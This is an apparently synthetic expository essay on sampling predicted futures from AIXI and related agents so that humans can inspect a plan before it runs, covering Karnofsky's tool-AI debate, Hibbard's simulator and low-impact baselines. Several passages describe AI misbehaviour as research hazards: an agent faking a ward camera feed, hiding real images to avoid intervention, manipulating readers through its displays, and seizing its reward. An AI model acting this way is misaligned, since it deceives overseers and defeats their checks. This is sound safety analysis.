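# Predicting an agent's effects on the world by sampling futures from AIXI and other universal-prior agents

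## How a universal prior turns a history into predicted futures

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from what it perceives, and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and described it at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). No computer can carry out its calculations, but its definition fits on one line, which makes it a convenient example when people argue about what a very capable agent would do.

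To compare its available actions, an agent of this kind has to predict what it will perceive after each one. Those predictions might also be useful to somebody else. If a robot is about to send an email, and its predictor covers the camera images and messages it would receive over the following month, a person could in principle sample a few of those predicted months and look at them before the email goes out. Whether the samples would show the email's effects on the world depends on how the predictions are produced.

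### Weighing programs

The predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, and in its original form it takes no actions at all. It sees a string of bits and has to give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's idea was to consider every program that could have printed the string so far, and to trust the shorter ones more. To make "every program" definite, one first fixes a universal machine, a reference computer that can imitate every other computer. Now feed this machine fair coin flips in place of a program. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. In Hutter's notation, the probability of a string x is

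ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Only minimal programs count, so padding a program with bits that the machine never reads adds nothing.) This weighting is Solomonoff's prior, also known as the universal prior.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has a small K because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a K close to a million, because no program much shorter than a full listing reproduces it. The shortest program for x contributes one term to the sum above, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). The error bound further down depends mostly on this inequality.

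The probability that a 1 follows the string x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Computing this ratio is equivalent to discarding every program whose output departs from x, rescaling the weights of the rest to sum to one, and adding up the weights of those that print a 1 next. The rescaled weights are the posterior. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the same kind of prediction as an average over probabilistic hypotheses, each weighted in proportion to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far. An observation that is unlikely under a hypothesis then lowers that hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. The two descriptions agree because, as Leike (2016) reports in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the sum over programs is equivalent to a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its K.

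Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the example of predicting what a robot's webcam will probably show next, given three years of footage. One hypothesis in the mixture is an exact simulation of a particular human who watches the same footage and guesses. This hypothesis is enormously long, so its starting weight is minute, but because that weight is above zero, the mixture can do worse than the human by only a bounded amount. The same is true for any other computable way of guessing.

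The choice of universal machine remains open. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, because the other machine needs a translator to run it. The translator has a fixed length, so changing machines shifts K by at most a constant and multiplies any weight by at most a constant factor. Perhaps these constants shouldn't be ignored, since a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30. Leike concludes that the constant can be large enough to prevent any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines, although prediction succeeds in the long run even on a terribly chosen one. Long-run success is not assured for agents that act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under some priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

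### Adding actions

At each step, AIXI outputs an action to its environment and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. In Leike's illustration, the agent is a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history is the full record of past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

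The hypotheses are now environment programs. An environment program q takes actions as input and returns percepts, and each percept may depend only on the actions up to that point. Hutter carries the old weights over unchanged:

ξ(percepts e₁…e_k, given actions a₁…a_k) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q that return e₁…e_k when fed a₁…a_k.

This weighted sum is the agent's mixture. The predicted probability of the next percept is again a ratio: the total weight of the programs that fit the history and return that percept after the proposed action, divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the history. The mixture conditions on actions but assigns them no probability, so somebody has to supply them.

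A mixture of three programs is enough to illustrate this. Suppose the agent has two actions, L and R, and each percept is a single bit.

| Program | Length | Behaviour | Prior weight | Posterior after three steps of L with percept 1 | Next percept after L | Next percept after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 3 bits | always returns 1 | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 1 |
| q2 | 4 bits | returns 1 after L, 0 after R | 1/16 | 2/7 | 1 | 0 |
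| q3 | 5 bits | returns 1 three times, then 0 | 1/32 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has pressed L three times and received 1 each time. All three programs fit that history, so none is ruled out. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and dividing each by the total gives the posterior in the table. If the agent presses L again, q1 and q2 return 1, so the predicted probability of percept 1 is 4/7 + 2/7 = 6/7. If it presses R instead, only q1 returns 1, so the probability is 4/7.

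AIXI's choice of action comes out of the same numbers. It looks ahead to some last step m, the horizon, and compares courses of action by their total expected reward:

best a_k = argmax over a_k, Σ over e_k, max over a_(k+1), Σ over e_(k+1), …, of (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k…e_m, given the history and a_k…a_m).

The sums and maxima alternate in the order in which events happen. The agent picks an action, averages over the percepts that might follow, picks the best next action for each of those percepts, and so on to the horizon. Suppose the percept in the example is also the reward, and the agent looks two steps ahead. Pressing L yields 1 with probability 6/7, after which only q1 and q2 remain and a second L is certain to yield another 1. With probability 1/7 it yields 0, only q3 remains, and no further reward is possible. The expected total reward is therefore 12/7. Pressing R yields 1 with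 probability 4/7, which leaves only q1 and a certain second reward. With probability 3/7 it yields 0, and switching back to L then yields 1 with probability 2/3, since q2 has twice the weight of q3. The expected total is 10/7, so AIXI presses L.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this agent is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a given environment.

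We can sample futures from AIXI because it uses a model to predict its percepts, but a universal agent doesn't need such a model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same Bayesian methods to predict its return, the total reward it will collect, given a history and an action. Samples from that predictor would show how much reward the agent might collect, but not what would happen in the world.

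### Drawing a sampled future

AIXI itself never draws samples. It sums over every percept sequence at once. But any mixture that gives probabilities to futures also allows one to draw futures at random with those probabilities, and a single concrete future is much easier for a person to look at than a sum over all of them. In principle the procedure is short:

1. Take the history and strike out every environment program that would have returned different percepts for the actions the agent took.
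2. Draw one of the surviving programs at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
3. Run the drawn program on the proposed actions, in order.
4. Record the percepts it returns. They make up one sampled future.
5. Go back to step 2 and draw again, until there are enough futures to count.

Suppose the proposal in the example is L followed by R. Drawing q1 gives the percepts 1, 1, drawing q2 gives 1, 0, and drawing q3 gives 0, 0. Over many draws, the proportions of these three futures approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

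It is important to stay with one program for the whole of a sampled future. Suppose someone redrew the program at every step from the posterior as it stands today. The future 0, 1 would then appear with probability 1/7 × 4/7 = 4/49, although none of the three programs can produce it. A person reading such samples would be looking at a world that starts under one set of laws and goes on under another. (Redrawing is fine if one first updates the posterior on the percepts sampled so far. By the chain rule of probability that comes to the same thing as keeping the program.)

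Thompson sampling, a method dating from 1933, already uses part of this procedure to choose an agent's actions. In the version Leike analyses, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the use considered here, a person inspects the draw before the agent does anything.

The person can inspect only a string of percepts. If the email in the opening example harms somebody the robot never sees or hears about, the harm may well occur inside the running program, but it leaves no trace in the recorded future unless some effect of it reaches the robot's inputs.

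The steps above take a fixed list of actions. Often the more interesting question is what will happen if the agent is left to itself. Answering it also requires the agent's policy, because the agent's later actions depend on its later percepts. Leike's notation distinguishes the two cases. With fixed actions, the probability of a future is the product of the environment's probabilities for each percept. Under a policy, the product alternates the policy's probability for each action with the environment's probability for each percept, so it covers actions and percepts together. To sample a future under a policy, one samples an action from the policy, passes it to the drawn program, appends the resulting percept to the history, and repeats.

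The two kinds of sample can be quite different. From the history in the example, the policy "press L after a 1 and R after a 0" produces L1, L1 with probability 6/7 and L0, R0 with probability 1/7. No fixed list of two actions can produce both futures, because their second actions differ.

Sampling takes far more computation when the policy is AIXI's own, because choosing each action in a sampled future requires a complete look-ahead over all continuations. Hutter points out that with a moving horizon, such as always looking 100 steps ahead, the best policy computed at one step can differ from the best policy computed at the next. Futures sampled under the agent's current plan are then not necessarily futures it will bring about. This problem goes away if the last step is fixed, or if, as in Leike's set-up, the agent gives the reward at any future moment the same discount no matter when it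 considers it.

### Programs that stop

The mixture includes programs that print a few symbols and then never print anything again. These programs cause its probabilities to sum to less than one. Mathematicians call a probability distribution with some of the probability missing a semimeasure.

If we add a fourth program to the example, q4, also of 5 bits, which returns 1 three times and then produces no more output, the weights after the same history are 4 : 2 : 1 : 1. For a further press of L, percept 1 now has probability 6/8 and percept 0 has probability 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is not assigned to any percept, so on average one sampled future in eight will break off.

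Leike describes two repairs. The first rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, keeping their ratios the same. The second removes every program that ever stops. Both restore the old forecast of 6/7 against 1/7 in this small case, but they can give different forecasts over longer futures. Another option is to leave the missing probability in place and interpret it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses interpreting it as the agent's chance of death, which earlier work had shown to be equivalent to a chance of entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

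The choice between these approaches affects how a reader interprets sampled futures. A sample that breaks off is a defect to be discarded under the first approach, but may be the most alarming sample of all under the second. The missing probability can also distort an agent's choices. In an example from Leike, an agent that seeks out surprising percepts has two possible actions. One would reveal which of two worlds the agent is in, but yields a percept only 10 percent of the time. The other can teach it nothing, but yields a percept half the time. If the missing probability is left in, the agent prefers the action that teaches it nothing.

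### How large the errors can be

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor of this kind makes only a limited amount of error, for ever, as long as some computable process generates the data. For binary sequences Hutter states the result as follows. Let μ be the true distribution. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the mixture gives to a 0 and the true probability of a 0, and square it. Average over the histories that μ might produce, and add up over all steps without end. The total satisfies

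Σ E[(ξ(next bit is 0) − μ(next bit is 0))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ),

up to an additive constant that does not depend on μ. If the shortest description of the true distribution takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347.

The reason is easiest to see when the truth is a single computable sequence. Let g be the probability that the mixture gave, at some step, to the bit that came next. The squared error at that step is (1 − g)², which never exceeds −½ ln g. The total squared error over all steps is therefore at most −½ times the logarithm of the product of all the g's. That product is the prior probability of the whole sequence, which is at least 2^(−K) by the earlier inequality, so the total is at most (K ln 2)/2. Because this limit covers all steps together, each bad forecast reduces the error that later forecasts can add.

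In the three-program example, suppose that q3 is true and the agent keeps pressing L. With the weights rescaled to sum to one, the mixture makes no error for three steps. The next percept is a 0, to which the mixture had given a probability of only 1/7, so the squared error is (6/7)², or about 0.73. After that only q3 is left and there are no more errors. The limit on the total squared error for a 5-bit true program is about 1.73.

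An error budget of 347 allows, on average, up to about 34,700 steps at which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more. Hutter has in mind percepts the size of video images, typically about 65,000 bits, so if the agent predicts bit by bit, those steps could all fit inside a single percept. But the budget grows in proportion to K, so a true distribution that takes a billion bits to describe has a budget a million times larger. For deterministic sequences, *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a limit of K ln 2 on the total unsquared error, or about 693 at 1,000 bits. Leike shows that the number of wrong guesses on such a sequence is at most about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates it.

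All of these limits apply to totals, and none determines when the errors occur. Leike also shows that the probability of the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. However long the history, some program like q3 still fits all of it and departs from the truth tomorrow, and we can never be sure after a given date that the errors are over. Li and Teng restate the guarantee in its current form, with a total squared error of the order of K(μ) in every computable environment at once, regardless of the sequence's length. This form of the guarantee holds only for the exact mixture.

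A sampled future usually runs for many steps, and the convergence results cover more than next-bit forecasts. Hutter gives a version for whole stretches of future percepts. In Leike's version, the mixture's probability for any statement about the entire infinite sequence approaches the true probability as the history grows. With enough history, events in sampled futures therefore come to occur with the right frequencies, including events far ahead.

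Both versions carry over to agents that act, but the error bound covers only forecasts along the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. The actions are, in Hutter's phrase, "pure spectators" in the proof, and the expectation is over the percepts that the true environment returns in response to them. If the agent in the example has only ever pressed L, the bound covers its forecasts for L but not its forecast of 4/7 after R.

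## Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to ask AIXI what its plan would do

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making advanced AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In the passages quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and some other high-scoring actions, so that a person can decide what to do.

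Karnofsky had sketched such a tool a year earlier, in emails to the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The simplest version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) has one line of code that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and a second that prints the prediction. Karnofsky compared the idea to Google Maps, which shows you a route and lets you change it, but doesn't drive your car. In a longer version, the program turns the user's request into a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action whose outcome scores best. Tallinn worried that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the predictor what to do and then does it.

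Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered for the institute, which he had co-founded. He counted four parts of the longer program that nobody had explained how to build: the grasp of what the user wants, the model of the world, a planner that manages without trying every action, and the explanation of the result. He also complained that most designers, when somebody explains how their design would go wrong, just answer that this isn't what they meant. He called Hutter a rare exception, whose mathematics was so unambiguous that Hutter himself came to see, after some discussion with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and take over its own reward. (A commenter reported that Hutter denied having said this.) Karnofsky took up the example. He did not consider AIXI a promising route to anything, but it gave both of them an equation to point at. In a comment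 under the post, he supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, and proposed the following:

- Step A: Write a program that computes an optimal policy from equation (20) in Hutter's paper, prints the policy in a form people can read, and answers questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" from AIXI's own probability function. The printing and the answering follow fixed algorithms, with no utility function behind them. The program contains no procedure for carrying out the policy.
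- Step B: Run the program and examine the policy with these aids. If it looks destructive, adjust the program, for example by changing the utility function, and run it again until the policy looks safe and desirable.
- Step C: Carry out the policy by some means other than the AIXI agent.
- Step D: Repeat B and C until the program reliably produces good policies. At that point more automation may be in order.

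Karnofsky claimed that one could make an AI safe by experimenting in this way, without needing a complete theory of safety before building anything.

The question-answering matters more to this proposal than it may seem, because people would learn little from reading the whole policy. A policy gives an action for every history, so even if the agent receives only one bit per step, a policy for 30 steps has about a billion entries.

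### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thought the main problem was in the first part of step A. AIXI's mixture is a sum over an enormous number of programs, and nothing fixes what the parts of those programs represent. One program might model the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields, and a third as giant moving paperclips. The users know only that each program ultimately predicts whether the next input bit will be 0 or 1, and the final forecast may sum over many such models.

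In the example of the robot about to send an email, two programs might fit its history equally well and predict the same reply. One contains a simulated recipient who reads the message, and the other contains only a statistical rule about which messages get which replies. Only the first program contains anything relevant to how the email will affect the recipient's mood, and that part isn't labeled.

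The same gap limits the goals that AIXI can have. Equation (20) scores sequences of inputs, and the reward is one of those inputs. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers can easily substitute any other function of the inputs, but they cannot get AIXI to optimise a quality of the external universe. He described a toy version of the problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where small patterns called gliders move across the grid. The task is to specify an agent that behaves as if it wanted gliders to exist, while leaving it free to work out what its universe consists of. Yudkowsky called this unsolved even with unlimited computing power. A commenter, cousin_it, replied that designers who know the rules of the grid can define a glider in terms of those rules. This doesn't work for AIXI, because its hypotheses may describe the grid in any terms.

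Yudkowsky also doubted that a simple algorithm could print the policy in readable form. AIXI's plans are "naked motor outputs", so the robot's plan would be a list of motor settings and data packets. A fixed algorithm can print that list, but to print "order the bolts from another supplier", it would have to find the supplier somewhere in AIXI's model of the world. Yudkowsky considered it impossible to make AIXI's thoughts readable to humans. He thought people might someday build a planner whose thoughts humans can read, though doing so would be hard at the least.

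Yudkowsky's last objection was that a person who asks about a plan's effects wants to hear about the ones that matter to them, and the system may not know which those are. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know that people value music might not mention the loss. It might also offer to free up a lot of computer storage without mentioning that it would do so by overwriting everyone's music. One could require it to report all changes to files, but then it would presumably have to report changes to its own internal files too. Every action has too many consequences for a person to hear them all.

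### Whether an interface would be enough

Karnofsky reduced these objections to two: AIXI's predictions are ultimately about a limited set of inputs, and people may not recognise anything in the way a computer models the world. He granted that both problems sound very difficult in the abstract, but wrote that ordinary software has repeatedly dealt with them. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and he would not understand a dump of its calculations. Yet it makes good predictions about the external world, such as that someone who follows its directions will arrive in reasonable time, and the map on the screen lets him understand them.

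Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant that every AI is like AIXI, only that people have to look much harder at an equation before concluding that it does what they want. He distrusted the comparison with Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. His own example was the winning entry in the million-dollar Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms. He expected that anyone would struggle to find out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for finding this out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had looked into it.

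Another commenter, JGWeissman, gave what is probably the better reply to Karnofsky. The Google Maps interface works because its designers knew in advance that every answer would be a route, settled which effects count, and decided that a line on a map is a good way to show a route. A tool that finds plans in any domain would have to work out for itself what to show, which requires some standard of what is useful to the user.

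### Sampling as a reply

A commenter, itaibn0, thought that Karnofsky had conceded too much. The commenter argued that programs are not black boxes, and that a system implementing AIXI could easily return a sample of typical expected futures, together with the programs that compress them. People could study the programs to learn how AIXI models its world, and could probably learn a lot from the futures alone. The futures contain only sensory data, but the users decide what to feed in, and itaibn0 suggested all of Wikipedia.

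Sampling futures gets around the missing vocabulary for questions about the inputs themselves. To draw a sample, one runs a program and records its output, so it doesn't matter whether the program models the world in terms of atoms or paperclips. It also doesn't matter that the complete forecast combines many models, since each draw uses only one. If the robot's inputs include its mailbox, anyone who can read email can read the predicted reply. So at least part of Karnofsky's question-answering is possible in principle without anyone knowing what goes on inside the programs.

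Sampling does not correct AIXI's goals, however, and combined with step B this could be dangerous. Suppose the programmers want the patients in a hospital ward to recover, and they score plans by what a camera in the ward shows. A plan that plays a recording of healthy patients in front of the camera can score as well as a plan that cures them, and it may be much easier. The sampled futures look the same under both plans, so if the programmers keep adjusting the utility function until the samples look good, they may well end up with the recording. A second camera that doesn't affect the score would help, since AIXI gains nothing directly by faking its pictures. But AIXI might still gain indirectly by faking them if people would intervene when they saw the real ones.

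Reading the program behind a sample could expose the recording, if the program simulates the ward and somebody can find the patients in it. But the universal prior gives more weight to short programs, and the shortest ones are hard to read. The shortest program for some data can't be compressed much, because if a much shorter program could print it, one could run the output and get the data from fewer bits than the minimum. It therefore has almost no redundancy, and most of what makes code readable (comments, descriptive names, a familiar layout) is redundancy. The commenter expected the programs to be very obfuscated but still comprehensible, reasoning that nothing optimises them to be incomprehensible.

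That may be right for simple worlds. The rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines, and a careful reader could probably recognise them in a very compact program. In a program that simulates a hospital, a reader might also recognise the laws of physics. But the patients would be patterns in the program's memory while it runs, and finding them is Yudkowsky's original problem. The search may also have to start again for each program drawn, because each may represent the world differently.

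The commenter's fallback was to reject any programs that people can't understand and move on to the next best candidates. This changes the forecast without any new evidence. In the three-program example from the previous section, the mixture gave percept 1 a probability of 4/7 after the untried action R. If q2 is the program people can't understand and we reject it, the remaining weights are 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 4/5.

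With sampling, the person who looks at the futures decides which effects count, so nothing in AIXI has to specify that anyone values music. If the grandmother's shelves are in view of the camera, a viewer can see that they have burned. However, watching the samples takes a long time. At one image per second, a sampled month comes to about 2.6 million images, which take 29 hours to watch at 25 images per second. A hundred samples would take four months of continuous viewing. A program could pick out the important minutes, but its author would have to specify what is important, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to do.

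### Plans made of innocuous steps

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argued that a dangerous plan from a tool AI of any kind would not look alarming to a person reading it. Its steps would be things like running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending an email to a certain politician, or perhaps just typing a sequence of commands, with no line that reads "kill all humans". The reader would therefore depend on the tool's summary of where the steps lead.

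The tool then needs a criterion for good summaries, and Armstrong argued that finding one becomes nearly the whole problem. If a summary counts as good when people in the future would agree with it, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree scores very well. The designers also cannot find a good criterion by Karnofsky's method of inspecting and adjusting, because they cannot judge a summary without knowing what it summarizes. They could train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered better than nothing but hardly a serious security measure.

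Sampled futures help most with this difficulty because they show a plan's consequences rather than its steps. If the predicted news reports from two years later describe an epidemic, a reader doesn't have to see what is wrong with funding the laboratory. This requires no summary, provided that the samples run for long enough and the inputs include the news.

Armstrong also expected bad plans to outnumber good ones so heavily that the tool's list might not include any good ones. This makes step B less safe than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of the program's plans are harmful, and that inspection catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and never rejects a good one. Out of 10,000 plans, 495 harmful ones and 100 good ones pass, so 83 percent of the plans that look safe are harmful. Inspection would have to catch 99.9 percent of the harmful plans to lower this to 9 percent.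 Checking may also get worse with time. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

### Whether the display is an action

A commenter named Nebu replied to itaibn0 with a list of questions about how a "Tool-AIXI" would work. One was whether a typed request for a cure for cancer would lead it to hypotheses about English and living organisms, when a simpler hypothesis is that the universe just delivers this particular string of bytes. Nebu's suspicion seems correct for a request on its own. The example sentence has 43 characters, or 344 bits at 8 bits each, and a program that stores it verbatim needs little more than that. A program that contains English grammar and biochemistry would be far longer. It can be favored only once the history is long enough for the regularities it captures to save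 more bits than it takes to encode them.

Nebu's most important question was whether Tool-AIXI treats the text it displays as an action. If it does, and it chooses actions by their expected utility, then it picks its words for their effect on the reader and is still an agent. If it doesn't treat the text as an action, Nebu couldn't see what its hypotheses would be, since AIXI's environment programs take actions as input.

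The formalism does allow an answer. The mixture gives no probabilities to actions, so a person can feed it the proposed plan's actions as hypothetical inputs and leave out the display. But the result is a forecast of a world in which the robot carries out the plan with its own motors. In step C, people read a printout and carry out the plan themselves. The forecast doesn't account for the possibility that they are slower than the robot or change their minds halfway through.

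One could instead enter "display this plan" as the action and let the environment programs predict what the readers do next. This would forecast the right event, but it would also forecast how people respond to being shown the plan, and at the first attempt the history would contain no example of anyone acting on such a display.

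## Hibbard's simulator and the comparison of futures with and without the agent

Karnofsky wanted to question AIXI about one plan at a time. In the same year, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed inspecting an entire AI design before anyone lets it act. Hibbard had earlier helped write Vis5D, a program for exploring weather simulations in three dimensions and over time, and his paper *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) treats a proposed AI much like a weather system. The paper proposes learning a model of the world, running the AI inside it many times, and looking at what happens.

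### From a history to an ensemble of futures

The model comes from a learner that observes the world without acting on it. To predict what an AI's actions would do, the learner needs a history in which some AI acts, but letting an untested system act would defeat the purpose. Hibbard therefore uses surrogates, which are many safe AI agents of roughly human ability, independent of the learner and of each other, that talk with people and show them images. The learner observes the people, the conversations and the physical objects around them for a period that its designers choose, and then reports its model. Hibbard proved in a companion paper that the learner reports the model accurately and does nothing else.

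This stage assumes that someone can already build safe AI agents with human-level ability. It also limits the history to the kinds of things such agents do, and a more capable agent may well do other things.

The learner's hypotheses are finite stochastic programs, which have limited memory and can make random choices. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 4^(−n), where AIXI would give it 2^(−n). The smaller weight keeps the total over all programs at or below one, because Hibbard allows every string of bits as a program and the 2^n programs of length n together weigh 2^(−n). The learner multiplies each program's prior weight by the probability it gives to the history, and keeps only the program with the highest product.

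Hibbard's example is a program that returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the observations so far are 1, 0, 1, the program gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that stores the sequence 1, 0, 1 gives it a probability of 1, about eight times as much. But each extra bit of length divides a program's weight by 4, so the storing program ends up with more weight only if it is at most one bit longer. Over a long history it ends up with less, because storing each observation takes about one bit, which divides its weight by 4, while each observation divides the probabilistic program's weight by only about 1.65 on average.

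This calculation always ends, unlike the one for AIXI's mixture. Some program of n bits stores the whole history and scores 4^(−n). Every longer program scores lower, so the learner only has to try programs of up to n bits. For a history of 1,000 bits, that still means more than 10^300 programs. Hibbard wanted a definition that a computer could evaluate at least in principle. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, argue that formal study of computable variants of AIXI can expose hazards in a class of agents before anyone builds one, much as early work on spaceflight preceded the first spacecraft.

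The system next simulates the proposed agent, which has its own utility function and its own discount on later rewards. The agent chooses actions by their expected utility according to the model. The system samples futures under this policy up to a fixed end date, as with AIXI, except that every run uses the same model. Because the model's observations are random, the runs differ, and many runs together form an ensemble of possible futures, as in weather forecasting.

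Hibbard records the model's internal states during each run as well as its observations. He imagines viewers who zoom over the simulated Earth, move back and forth in time, and compare several runs side by side. To find people and objects, the system matches descriptions of them against the images and sounds that the model would return to its sensors. This avoids having to decode the program's memory, the difficulty Yudkowsky raised, but viewers can only see places where the simulated world has a sensor. Other functions would compute statistics from each run, such as measures of people's wealth and health.

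These runs show the future that the design predicts will satisfy its aims, and Hibbard does not claim that they are accurate predictions. This caveat matters because the agent plans with the same model that then responds to its actions. If the model wrongly treats a new drug as harmless and the agent aims to cure as many people as possible, the agent gives everyone the drug, the simulated patients recover, and no run can reveal the mistake. If the agent instead aims to produce as many pills as possible, the runs may show factories spreading over farmland, and viewers can see that something is wrong with the aim even though the model is mistaken about the drug. The system is therefore a much better test of an agent's utility function than of its model.

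### What a single model hides

Hibbard argued that in a finite universe an agent with one best model does as well as an agent with AIXI's mixture. That is hard to accept for forecasts from a limited history. For example, an agent that manages a fishery might have two programs that fit the record of past catches. The fish recover from heavy fishing in one program, which has a posterior of 60 percent, and die out in the other, which has 40 percent. Hibbard's learner keeps only the first program, so extinction never appears, however many simulations are run. Sampling from the mixture would show it in about 40 runs out of 100. With thousands of programs, the best one could have a posterior of only 1 percent. The simulated agent also plans as if extinction were impossible, so it takes no precautions that might alert a viewer.

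In the three-program example, the learner would keep q1 and forecast percept 1 with certainty after the untried action R. The mixture gives that percept probability 4/7, or 16/21 with Hibbard's prior weights.

In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard acknowledges that the single model follows Occam's razor but ignores Epicurus' principle of keeping all explanations. As an alternative, he gives a sum over all finite stochastic programs. No finite calculation yields this sum exactly, but it can be approximated as closely as desired because the very long programs have little total weight.

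A longer history often corrects a bad choice of model, but Hibbard shows that it doesn't always. A random process can produce a misleading stretch at the start and then move permanently into other states. A wrong program may fit that stretch so well that it is still chosen however long the history grows. If one allows only programs that settle into a single set of states and keep revisiting them, the chosen program eventually behaves very much like the true one.

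Choosing one model by its length and fit, which statisticians call minimum description length (MDL), may converge slowly. Poland and Hutter proved in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that MDL's predictions converge to the truth when the true process is among the hypotheses. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* gives bounds on the single model's total error that grow with the inverse of the truth's prior weight, while the mixture's bound grows only with the logarithm of that inverse. A true program of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a million under Hibbard's prior, so the mixture's bound is about 14 and the single model's is on the order of a million. These are worst-case bounds, but some examples reach them.

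### How many futures to draw

Even with a perfect model, an ensemble can miss rare events. If something happens in 1 percent of futures, a hundred runs will miss it more than a third of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 runs, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. An event with a probability of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. At the viewing speed assumed earlier, 29 hours for a month of images, watching every run nonstop would take about a year in the first case and almost ten years in the second. Hibbard's automatic measurements would save most of that time, provided somebody has thought to measure something that would reveal the event.

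A chance of 0.1 percent may sound small enough to ignore. For a plan that could cause a war it obviously isn't.

### Futures with the AI and without it

Suppose an epidemic breaks out in 2 percent of the sampled futures. It might be just as likely without the AI, so to call it an effect of the AI, we need a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Including a baseline also requires more samples. We would need about 2,300 runs with the AI and another 2,300 without it to detect that the AI raises the chance of an epidemic from 1 to 2 percent, at the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference).

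Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out such a baseline for a different purpose. They wanted an AI that does a task, such as filtering spam, without otherwise changing the world much, and so they gave it the utility

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. To define R, they compare the world given that somebody successfully switched the AI on with the world given that the AI stayed off.

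Comparing futures with and without the AI requires both cases to have a probability above zero. The signal that switches the AI on therefore runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI almost always comes on, but the forecast for the case where it stays off is still well defined. Comparing conditional probabilities shows what the state of the switch is evidence for, which can differ from what it causes. Here the two should be nearly the same, because hardly anything else in the world depends on a random fluctuation in the gas. The difference could be larger for an agent's own choices, which may be correlated with much more of the world.

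If the signal fails, however, the people who built the AI will probably try again, so the baseline is not quite a world without the AI. Over a year, the comparison might then be between an AI that started on Monday and one that started on Tuesday. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this difficulty and suggest adapting other methods to it, but leave out the details.

Described down to the last atom, a world with the AI on is never identical to one with it off. So they describe worlds coarsely, by the values of a large number of variables: the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. Two worlds with the same values count as the same. The AI's own electricity consumption has to stay off the list, because it reveals directly whether the AI is on, but the consumption of the whole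 county can go on it. One version of R is the largest difference, over all combinations of values V, between the two probabilities:

R = max over V of |P(V, given on) − P(V, given off)|.

Nobody has to measure these variables, and their definitions can be crude. For example, the stock exchange's closing figures could be defined as the signal on a certain wire. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of a billion unrelated quantities.

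However, the chosen maximum seems to catch an AI that forces the world into one particular state more easily than one that shifts it broadly. A billion variables have so many combinations that each one may be extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off. The largest difference in probability is then tiny, even if the AI moves the world into entirely different combinations. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but don't settle on one. Anyone comparing sampled futures would have to look at the variables singly or in small groups anyway, because no two samples would agree on all billion of them.

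### Discounting the weather

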